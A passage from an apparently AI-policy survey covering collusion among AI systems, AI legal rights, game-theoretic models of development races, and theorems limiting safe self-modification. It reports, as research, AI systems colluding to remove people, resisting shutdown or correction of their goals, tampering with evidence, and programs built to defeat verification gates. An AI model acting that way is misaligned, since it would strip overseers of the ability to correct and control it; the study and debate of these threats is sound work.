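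Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and goals, free communication, and repeated dealings in which each participant can see what the others do. His design reverses these conditions. It uses many different systems, restricts what passes between them and withholds information about the wider situation. Each model stays fixed and keeps no memory of previous problems, so it cannot build trust with a partner. Above all, a deception should fail if even one critic exposes it. This is the case in the top row of the table, where using several systems has the greatest advantage over using one.

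Yudkowsky has answered that very capable systems would find a way around any such arrangement. If twenty superintelligent systems would all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, he thinks it naive to expect them to choose betrayal because people designed the situation that way. They might not need to communicate, since each could work out how the others were likely to reason and cooperate if it expected enough of them to do the same.

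AI systems would not need common goals to cooperate against people, either. Two systems that wanted completely different futures might both prefer to remove people and toss a coin for control rather than give people time to switch them both off. People could not join the deal, because they could neither predict such systems nor check their promises. The resulting balance of power among the AI systems would exclude people.

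Yudkowsky also objects to building the watchdogs at all, because a system that looks for deception has to be good at reasoning about minds and deception, and those are the skills it would need to deceive people. He would rather build one system that worked on a narrow engineering problem and never reasoned about minds, with an alarm that went off if it started to.

Drexler rejects the view that each AI system is a mind with its own long-term plans. He argues that developers can get extremely capable work from systems that only answer questions or complete limited tasks, so they do not have to build agents that would want to join a conspiracy. Yudkowsky allows that people might keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks how those systems would protect anyone from stronger ones that arrived a few months later. Drexler proposes using the weaker systems to plan and build defences before the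 stronger ones arrive, with some systems searching for ways to attack and others for ways to stop the attacks.

Drexler has not proved that his conditions would hold against superintelligent systems, and Yudkowsky has not shown that every useful system would be the kind of agent that makes deals. But Drexler's argument covers a process that somebody has carefully arranged, not an open market. If ten developers release agents that keep memories, talk freely and deal with one another every day, they create most of the conditions that he lists as favouring collusion. In experiments, weaker AI agents have already learned to keep prices high together.

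A freeze on self-modification would support Drexler's plan, because the plan relies on fixed models without lasting memories. A cap on the number of systems would weaken it by making collusion easier, because fewer systems would have to take part. A cap on the number of developers would not necessarily make collusion easier, though systems from the same developer might share more flaws.

### Giving AI systems a stake in peace

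Even if people can't keep AI systems from acting together, they might still be able to make peace more attractive than attack. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes attack more attractive. An AI system is its developer's property, and a developer that finds it even partly misaligned has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. A capable system would expect this and resist, which would give people more reason to strike first. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

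Threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down would not solve the problem either, because the system could not trust people to honour that right as it grew more powerful, and whatever it gained would come at people's expense.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Courts could not enforce a promise between people and AI systems not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. But they could enforce many small bargains, such as computing time in return for a new medicine. Each bargain would benefit both sides, and an attack would end all future bargains. AI systems with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them from fraud or violence.

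Whether an AI system gains more from peace with people than from attacking them depends on how much they can offer it. Suppose defeating people would be worth 20 to the system after subtracting its losses in the fight. Trade with people brings it 3 a year, and it values each year's trade at 90% of the previous year's. Trade is then worth 30 in total, so the system prefers peace. If trade brought only 1 a year, the total would be 10, and the system would prefer to attack.

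Because of comparative advantage, Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than most writers assume. Even if an AI system could do every job better than a person, its time might be so valuable elsewhere that it would pay people to do the simpler work. For example, a system that could earn $100 an hour from research would lose money by spending an hour on repairs that a person would do for $20.

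This works while AI labour is scarce. If developers, or the systems themselves, can cheaply make another copy to do the repairs, the person's wage has to compete with the cost of running that copy. It could then fall below what a person needs to live on, particularly if AI systems were also bidding for the same land and energy. Trade might continue, but it would no longer support people or give AI systems much reason to keep the peace.

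Salib and Goldstein do not present these rights as a complete solution, and they discuss the risk that AI systems would use their earnings to gain power. The proposal also faces the commitment problem that Fearon described, since a system that is willing to trade today may no longer be willing after it improves itself. A freeze on self-modification would slow that change, but keeping human work valuable might also require a limit on copies of AI systems.

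## Game-theoretic models of how the number of competitors affects risk

Whether reducing the number of developers from ten to two would help depends on what each one gains by going ahead and who bears the damage if something goes wrong. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes assumptions about both explicit. Its models can show when a limit on numbers would reduce the danger and when it would make no difference, though they can't measure how dangerous AI is.

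A player has a dominant strategy if one choice is best for that player whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. A game can have more than one equilibrium. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium.

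### Two developers and one decision

Conitzer analysed the decision to start RSI as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. A player that starts gains a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r to each player, including itself.

If both players start, each player's total damage depends on how the two risks are related, and Conitzer considers two extremes. At one extreme, the risks add up and each player suffers 2r. At the other, the risk is shared, for example because RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, whoever starts it. A second project then adds no danger, so the damage stays at r.

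In the table, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| Risk | Both start | Only A starts | Only B starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up, r = 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 | −1/4, 3/4 | 0, 0 |
| Adds up, r = 3/4 | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |
| Adds up, r = 3/2 | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Shared, r = 3/2 | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

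When risks add up, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other player does, so starting is dominant if r is below 1. At r = 1/4 both players start and both gain. At r = 3/4 both still start, but each ends up with −1/2 instead of the 0 they would have had if neither had started. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one that Salib and Goldstein described between people and AI systems. At r = 3/2 starting lowers the starter's own payoff, so a player who understood the risk would not start, even without a treaty.

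When the risk is shared and r = 3/2, neither choice is dominant. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too. But if B has started, A already faces the full damage, so A does better to start and collect the benefit. The game therefore has two equilibria, one where both start and one where neither does. Conitzer calls this a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each could catch a hare alone.

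He prefers a story about two tenants in a house that may be so flammable that one candle would burn down both flats. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if one already burns candles, the other gains nothing by going without.

Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad equilibrium, because doing nothing seems to be the default. His best explanation is that developers pushed ahead with earlier, less dangerous kinds of AI, so each expects the others to push ahead with RSI too.

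The two games call for different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by breaking an agreement even if the other is certain to keep it, so a treaty would have to change the payoffs, for instance by adding penalties. In a Stag Hunt, a player who is confident that the other won't race has no reason to race either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build superintelligence is a Stag Hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, because the race would be so dangerous that both states would prefer to cooperate.

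Roussel and colleagues found that whether states race depends on how bad a loss of control would be and how evenly matched the two states are. In their model, a state can pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the states are nearly level and the harm from a catastrophe is small compared with the prize, both race. If the harm is large enough, each pauses in its own interest. Some cases between these are Stag Hunts. But if one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races, since that is the weaker one's only chance of winning. Conitzer's game can't produce this outcome because its players are identical.

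### From two players to many

Conitzer's article covers only two players. The extension below, which is not his, keeps his payoffs and lets the number of players, n, vary.

If risks add up and everyone starts, each player receives 1 − nr. Starting still changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, so it remains dominant whenever r is below 1. But all the players would prefer that nobody started if 1 − nr is negative. They therefore race to their own loss when

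1/n < r < 1

Two players race to their own loss when r is between 1/2 and 1, and ten do so when r is between 1/10 and 1. At r = 0.3, ten players would each lose 2, but limiting the number to two would let each gain 0.4. At r = 0.75, two players would still race to their own loss, but each would lose 0.5, compared with 6.5 with ten players.

A race that benefits the players can still harm everyone else. People who own no part of any project bear the damage, nr, but get none of the benefit. At r = 0.3, they would lose 0.6 with two players and 3 with ten, so they would prefer fewer players and, ideally, no race.

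If the risk is shared, the number of players, n, does not change the equilibria. A player who expects someone else to start gets 1 − r by starting and −r by holding back, and so starts. A player who expects everyone else to hold back gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by holding back, and so starts only if r is below 1. Neither comparison depends on n. When r is above 1, "everyone starts" and "nobody starts" are both equilibria for any n of at least two.

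The number of players can still affect which equilibrium they reach. When r is above 1, holding back is worthwhile only if the chance that any rival will start is below 1 − 1/r. When r = 3/2, that limit is one third, which a single rival's chance of starting must stay below, but if there are nine rivals who decide independently, each one's chance must be below about 4.4%.

Experiments with people suggest that this kind of trust breaks down quickly as groups grow. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber compiled results from a version of the Stag Hunt in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earns the most if all pick 7, but a player who picks 7 loses money if anyone else picks 1. By the fifth round, 86% of pairs had reached the best outcome, compared with 18% of groups of three and none of the 24 groups of six or more. Unlike developers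 and governments, the players could not talk to one another, but Weber notes that large groups struggle to coordinate even when they can communicate.

Most real risks probably lie between Conitzer's two extremes. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an undated online essay, describes another Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company's project has its own chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. Two companies can each earn 1 by acting safely. A risky action triples a company's payoff but adds a 50% chance that both receive nothing. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and the other 0.5. If both do, each can expect 0.75.

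If more companies joined on the same terms, taking the risk would still be each company's dominant strategy, and the chance of avoiding disaster would halve with each added company, from 50% with one to 25% with two and 0.1% with ten. Cutting the number from ten to five would raise the chance only to about 3%. When each company is this dangerous, a limit on their number has to be very low to make much difference.

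### Racing to the Precipice

Developers can also choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

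A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is high, skill largely decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety, but when µ is low, skimping can easily decide who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the equilibrium for three states of knowledge.

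If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, every team chooses the same safety level, µ/(en), or full safety once µ reaches en. A team's skimping on safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With two teams, each has an even chance of winning and so bears half of the extra risk it takes, but with five it bears only a fifth, so it loses less by skimping.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams therefore take less risk.

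If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. With a lead of Δ over the runner-up, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Adding teams tends to shrink the lead, which averages µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five.

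The table applies their formulas to an enmity of 0.5. Each cell gives the chance of disaster with two teams and then with five.

| What teams know | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0%, 60% | 0%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Only their own | 56%, 72% | 19%, 44% | 4.7%, 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42%, 67% | 23%, 45% | 12%, 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks. Five teams are less likely than two to all be weak, so the winner is more likely to be strong and careful. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two when µ passes about 3.8. By then the chance of disaster is only about 5%, and having five teams rather than two never lowers it by as much as two percentage points.

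Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The risk is usually higher when they know every team's capability than when they know only their own, though the table shows the reverse at µ = 1. Rivals that publish test results to build trust could therefore make a close race more dangerous by revealing how small the gap is.

In this model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, whereas in Conitzer's additive game every project adds danger. If losing teams could also cause disasters, the small advantage of having five teams might disappear.

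### Models from 2026

Many models of AI races have only two players, so they can't show how risk changes with the number of competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, calls a symmetric two-player race standard in economic models of this kind. Two models from 2026 vary the number, and in both, more competitors make the race riskier.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects a net loss from achieving AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether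 or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power would help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but it can make AGI safer when there are few, because they put some of the extra resources into safety. A government that allowed only two or three developers and also rationed their computing power could therefore lose some of the safety gained by limiting their number. Adding a cautious public project as a competitor can even reduce the risk, because private firms respond by taking more care.

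*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies a similar race. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing to devote to making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Moving slowly gives safety research time to catch up, but a lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

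A lab will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

Nd + (N − 1)κπ

N is the number of labs, d is the rate at which they discount future profits (0.25% a month), κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning (7.5% a month), and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The required reduction is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. It rises because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to win the prize from.

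| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| One pace for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In this model, how fast the labs may go matters much more than whether there are two or three of them. Cutting three labs to two lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while holding all three to the pace that would maximize their joint profit lowers it by 69 points. If only one of the three labs slows to that pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Cutting five labs to four does nothing, because in both cases the labs race as fast as the model allows.

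These figures depend on Gan's starting assumptions. He took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would spend half their computing on research. When he started from 25% instead, a common pace lowered the risk by only 21 percentage points. Gan also assumed that adding labs does not increase the industry's total hazard if they all keep to the same pace. When he gave each lab a fixed hazard of its own, labs sometimes slowed as others joined, but the total risk still rose from one lab to five in every case he calculated.

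Gan found a way to slow the labs without limiting their number or setting their pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common pace. Labs would receive their rivals' discoveries, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn only how strong their rivals are. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings. Publication would also help foreign rivals and, if Herd is right about malicious owners, some of the people most likely to misuse AI.

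*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead models two firms that can change their speed at any moment in the race, where the danger depends on how far their capabilities are ahead of safety. When neither firm leads, both pause if this safety gap is fairly small and race if it is larger. Two profit-seeking firms might therefore slow down without a treaty, but only before the gap grows too large.

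### What the models leave out

All these models focus on the danger of racing. They leave out most of what people might lose if only one or two developers remained, such as rivals able to resist a misaligned system or an owner trying to seize power. They also don't treat the AI systems as players that make choices. A model of Oesterheld's race between AI systems would need players whose goals could change during the game.

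Deception could change how the players behave. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows everyone's capability chooses its safety level based on the size of its lead, so false information could mislead it. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it would choose a safety level of 0.2. If the runner-up could make the lead look like 0.5, the leader would take full precautions, and the runner-up could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9. That would be safer than an honest race, but a leader that came to expect such tricks would have reason to cut its precautions even when it seemed far ahead. Gan notes that a lab can also improve its odds by secretly breaking an agreement to go slowly.

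Copies make it unclear whether n should be the number of developers or the number of projects. Suppose a rule allows only two developers, but each starts five RSI projects, and every project brings its owner a benefit of 1 and does r of damage to everyone, including the owner. The developers would race and end up worse off only when r is between 1/2 and 1, the same range as if they had one project each. But everyone else would suffer damage of 10r, the same as with ten developers running one project each. A limit on developers therefore helps outsiders only if it also reduces the number of dangerous projects.

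The models also fix the number of players in advance, whereas a real limit would have to keep newcomers out. If risks add up and r is below 1, an outsider gains 1 − r by joining, regardless of how many others there are, so every developer excluded by a cap has a reason to break it. If the risk is shared and r is above 1, outsiders have no reason to join until somebody starts, and then all of them have one.

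An agreement that already works can survive the arrival of newcomers. Weber started with pairs of players and gradually enlarged the groups to twelve. When the newcomers had seen the earlier results, several groups continued to do better than groups that had started with twelve, and some kept the best possible outcome. Every group whose newcomers had not seen those results fell to the worst outcome. Two developers that had visibly kept an agreement might therefore be able to bring in others, although breaking a real agreement could be worth billions of dollars, compared with a few cents in the experiment.

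Developers may also misjudge r. Both players in Conitzer's model know its value, but real developers would act on their own estimates. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when several people can each take a risky step, and each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take it more often than is best, even if all of them want only what is good for everyone.

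In the shared-risk game, this means the number of players matters after all. Suppose r is really 3/2, but each developer has an independent 10% chance of believing it is below 1. The chance that at least one starts by mistake is 19% with two developers and 65% with ten. Once one has started, the others gain by starting too, even if they judged the risk correctly.

AI systems that advised developers, or made such decisions for them, could also be wrong. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played a race in which unsafe development was faster but could make the winner lose everything. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. In races with three to five players, the effect of group size varied from model to model. If all the developers relied on the same model for advice,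 they might all misjudge r, and limiting their number would do little to prevent the mistake.

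## Proofs and arguments about when self-modification can be made safe

A freeze on self-modification blocks useful changes along with dangerous ones. If someone could reliably tell them apart, a system could keep improving without putting people at risk. This would require a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it takes effect. A gate can err by accepting a bad change or rejecting a good one, and a full freeze is a gate that rejects everything. Several theorems limit how good a gate can be, but they rest on conditions that still allow some options between a full freeze and no rule at all.

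### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program has the property. A program's behaviour here means the output it gives for each input. A fact about a program's text, such as its length, is easy to check, but safety depends on behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore concludes that no procedure can determine, for every AGI, whether it is aligned.

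Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how to construct, for any automatic gate, a program that defeats it. The program contains a copy of the gate and runs it on its own code. It then behaves badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so either answer is wrong. A gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it is allowed to err up to a third of the time on each candidate. Keeping the gate secret makes such a program harder to write, but the program still exists.

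The theorem concerns a gate that must be right about every possible program, which is much more than a developer needs. A gate that rejects whatever it can't verify will miss some improvements but remain safe, and developers can choose designs that are easy to check. Even *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) allows that some restricted systems may be verifiable, though it considers a general procedure for AI in open-ended use unlikely. The theorem doesn't cover human reviewers, because they are not a fixed program, but their judgements can still be wrong.

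Moser and colleagues also show how an automatic gate can regain a guarantee. The gate runs a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time each and accepts a candidate only if it scores better than the current system. The trick program fails against this gate because running a copy of the gate takes longer than the time allowed.

This guarantee covers only the score. Suppose a system can solve ten tasks, but all too slowly to count, so it scores 0. Each update then makes it solve one task fast enough to count but leaves it unable to solve another. The gate would accept every update because each one raises the score. After five updates, the system scores 5 but can solve only five of the ten tasks. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend occasional tests with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

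### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A different difficulty arises when a system has to approve a successor that will make its own decisions. Let T be a consistent set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that, for any sentence φ:

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

Suppose an AI system acts only when it has proved in the formal system T that the action is safe, and it is considering handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future actions in advance. It could try to argue instead that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe in T, that whatever T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

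Löb's theorem prevents a consistent formal system T from proving that whatever it proves is true. T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that it can already prove. If T could prove this statement when φ is "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) makes the general point that a system can't establish unrestricted trust in its own proofs from within. A system could vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor would need its own successor to be weaker still. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

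Many narrower checks are still possible despite the obstacle. A system can still prove that a new routine gives the same answers as the old one in less time, and people can decide to trust the axioms. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A reader's comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about this research, similarly proposes keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed while the rest becomes more capable.

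Systems that weigh probabilities may avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with this observation and sketches conditions under which such systems would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Today's language models also do not act on formal proofs, so we can infer little from the theorem about whether their successors would be safe.

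Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, thinks researchers gave the obstacle too much attention, since proofs can fail for more ordinary reasons. A proof may rest on a bad description of the world, or the people verifying it may make mistakes, as he says happened before the failed first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. He would introduce changes gradually, for example by running a new component slowly at first, installing it in only a few copies, and keeping some old versions running unchanged. But he concedes that tests on a running system may come too late if it is already smarter than anything before it.

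### The cost of waiting for proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the strictest alternative to a freeze on self-modification. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. If its axioms are sound and describe the world correctly, it never accepts a harmful change by mistake. But Moser and colleagues prove that any test of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements. They don't establish what share of the useful ones it would miss.

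The share of improvements that come with a proof matters in a race. Suppose each improvement makes a system 1% more capable and only one in ten comes with a proof. After 200 improvements, a system that adopts them all is 7.3 times as capable as it was at the start, while one that waits for proofs is only 1.2 times as capable. This is the disadvantage that Oesterheld expected careful systems to suffer. A proof requirement that every system obeyed would remove this disadvantage and still let them all make some progress, but any system that could break it in secret would pull ahead, as it would under a freeze.

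Statistical evidence is easier to obtain than proof. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that adopts a change only after tests give strong enough evidence of improvement. It divides a fixed allowance for error among all the changes it will ever consider. If the tests are valid, the chance that it ever adopts a change that is not an improvement stays below a level the user sets. As with the time-limited gate, the guarantee covers only the objective the tests measure.

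### Gates that sometimes make mistakes

An overall allowance for error is necessary because small risks accumulate. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous changes, and its mistakes are independent. After 100 dangerous changes, the chance that it has let at least one through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. After 500 it is over 99%. At any constant error rate above zero, a gate that keeps meeting dangerous changes will eventually accept one.

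The gate could instead become stricter over time. If it wrongly accepts 1% of dangerous changes at the first step, a quarter of 1% at the second, a ninth of 1% at the third and so on, the chance that it ever accepts a dangerous change is at most about 1.6%, the sum of these rates over infinitely many steps.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can become this strict and still let improvements through. Let δₙ be the share of dangerous changes that it accepts at step n, and tₙ the share of safe ones. Scrivens requires that

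δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite, and t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite

The condition on δₙ limits the total risk, and the condition on tₙ ensures that improvement continues. Scrivens treats every safe change as useful, which can overstate how much improvement the gate allows.

The main result concerns gates that classify changes by some set of measured features, much as a safety evaluation labels a model safe or unsafe from its test results. If safe and dangerous changes overlap on those features, then

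tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how different the two kinds of change look. If δₙ falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, for some p above 1, the safe acceptance rates tₙ also have a finite sum. The gate can therefore meet the condition on risk only by eventually rejecting almost everything, which amounts to a freeze.

The table shows how quickly this happens with the best possible classifier. It assumes that the gate receives one score for each change, that the scores of safe and dangerous changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart, and that the error rates δₙ add up to 1.

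| Proposed changes | Dangerous changes accepted | Safe changes accepted | Number accepted if all were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.33% | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0087% | 87 |

Even this allowance for error is lenient, because if all the proposals were dangerous, the chance of accepting at least one would be about 63% in every row.

The impossibility result assumes that the features never cleanly separate safe changes from dangerous ones, that the changes vary continuously, and that the mix of proposals stays much the same over time, though Scrivens partly relaxes this last assumption. It also assumes that the error rates fall fast enough. If they fall more slowly, for example as 1/(n ln² n), their sum is still finite, and a classifier might meet both requirements. The limits in the table would still apply, because they hold however the allowance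 is spread over a given number of changes.

Scrivens also describes a gate that the result does not apply to. It requires an already verified system with a safety margin m, the distance between the system's behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour, and a number L that limits how far the behaviour can move for each unit of change in the weights. Any change smaller than m/L must then be safe. With a margin of 10 and an L of 2, for example, the gate accepts every change smaller than 5 and rejects the rest. It never accepts a dangerous change, however many are proposed. If half of one million safe proposals were small enough, it would accept 500,000, compared with the classifier's 87.

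This gate succeeds because no change within that distance is dangerous, so the theorem's assumption of overlap doesn't hold. A classifier that measured the same distance could do equally well. The theorem therefore limits gates that judge by ambiguous evidence, and the remedy is to find a region where the evidence is clear.

Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In this test, "safe" meant only that a change did not make the model much worse at predicting text. The method accepted about 35% of safe changes, and all 50 of the accepted changes that Scrivens tested were safe. Scrivens estimated L from samples and did not prove it. For a model with seven billion parameters, a formula in the same work allows only about two training steps before someone would have to verify the system again.

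In principle, then, a developer could allow small changes around a verified system and forbid the rest. This would work much better for minor adjustments than for recursive self-improvement, which might involve entirely new designs. The developer would also need a way to measure how far a system is from dangerous behaviour, and nobody has such a measure for a system's goals. The mechanism that approves changes would also have to stay fixed. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that if a system changes the mechanism that selects later changes, the earlier guarantees need checking again.

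### Whether a system would alter its own goals

People would depend less on a gate if AI systems had their own reasons to leave their goals alone. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a rational agent would leave its goals alone. It gives the example of a chess-playing AI system that finds a bug that lets it replace its goal of winning with one that gives full marks for anything.

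"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present goals but ignores how a modification will change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present goals, and it predicts how a modification would change its later behaviour.

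Suppose the chess player wins 60% of its games now but would win only 10% if it stopped caring about winning. The three agents would then value the choice as follows.

| Agent | Keeps its goal | Replaces its goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1.0 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent makes only modifications that leave its actions equally good by its original goals. For example, it may speed up its code. It does not need a rule against self-modification, because it has no reason to make a harmful change.

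This is reassuring only if the original goals are good. The same agent would resist its designers if they tried to correct a mistake in those goals. If they had built it to learn its goals gradually from people, it would have a reason to stop learning. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that tampers with its evidence, for instance by altering the chess program to report wins that never happened.

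The agents in the model also know exactly what each modification will do. They already choose the best available action, so they gain nothing by becoming more capable. In the race that Oesterheld described, by contrast, a system would gain a lot from a change but could not be sure how the change would affect its goals.

### Whether a capable AI would fear its successor

The uncertainty itself might make a system cautious. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable AI would face the same danger from an improved version of itself that people face from AI. A more powerful successor with different goals could take its resources or destroy it. Salib uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-directed system would act, whether or not it has feelings.

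An AI could give its successor its own goal and still face the danger. Salib's example is a system trained to make paper clips. If its reward counts only the clips it makes itself, a successor with a copy of that reward will be a rival. Even if both share a single reward, the successor may learn to value something else. The original may have learned to value bending metal because that earned rewards during training. Its successor may discover that casting clips is more efficient and learn to value casting, which would make it misaligned by the original's standards.

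This kind of error occurs in practice. Salib describes an AI system trained to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When it later had twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. An AI that wanted to pass on what it had actually learned to value would first have to find those values among billions of numbers. Nobody knew how to do this when Salib wrote, and he expected it to be about as hard for AI systems as for people.

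Whether an AI would improve itself depends on the order in which it acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a misaligned successor, and aligning a successor to itself. Once it can improve itself, it will hold back only while it recognises the risk and cannot yet remove it, so the ability to align a successor must come last. In that case, an AI that recognises the risk before it can improve itself does not start until it can align its successor. If it can improve itself first, it does so until it recognises the risk, then stops.

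Salib thinks AI systems will most likely learn to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems. An AI has to understand that it has goals, and that a stronger system might pursue different ones, before it can deliberately improve itself. Self-improvement also takes advanced research skills. Alignment should be harder still, because there are many ways to build a capable AI and probably few that give it the right goals. Most people can understand the danger, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the decision is left to AI systems.

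AI systems may not get to decide whether successors are built. Models that can explain these risks already write most of the code at Anthropic, including for work on later models. Salib would not count this as self-improvement, because people direct it, but it shows that a successor can be built without any AI deciding it wants one. A system might also improve a great deal through changes that seem unlikely to affect its goals, such as better tools or faster chips. Salib replies that even a large increase in speed could change a system's priorities, though this is much less certain than the risk from retraining it.

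A race of the kind Oesterheld described could also lead a cautious system to risk improving itself. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of building a successor that shares its goals and can achieve them, and that a misaligned successor would be worthless to it. If it has a 50% chance of achieving its goals without improving, it should not build a successor. But if a rival's progress cuts that chance to 10%, it should build one.

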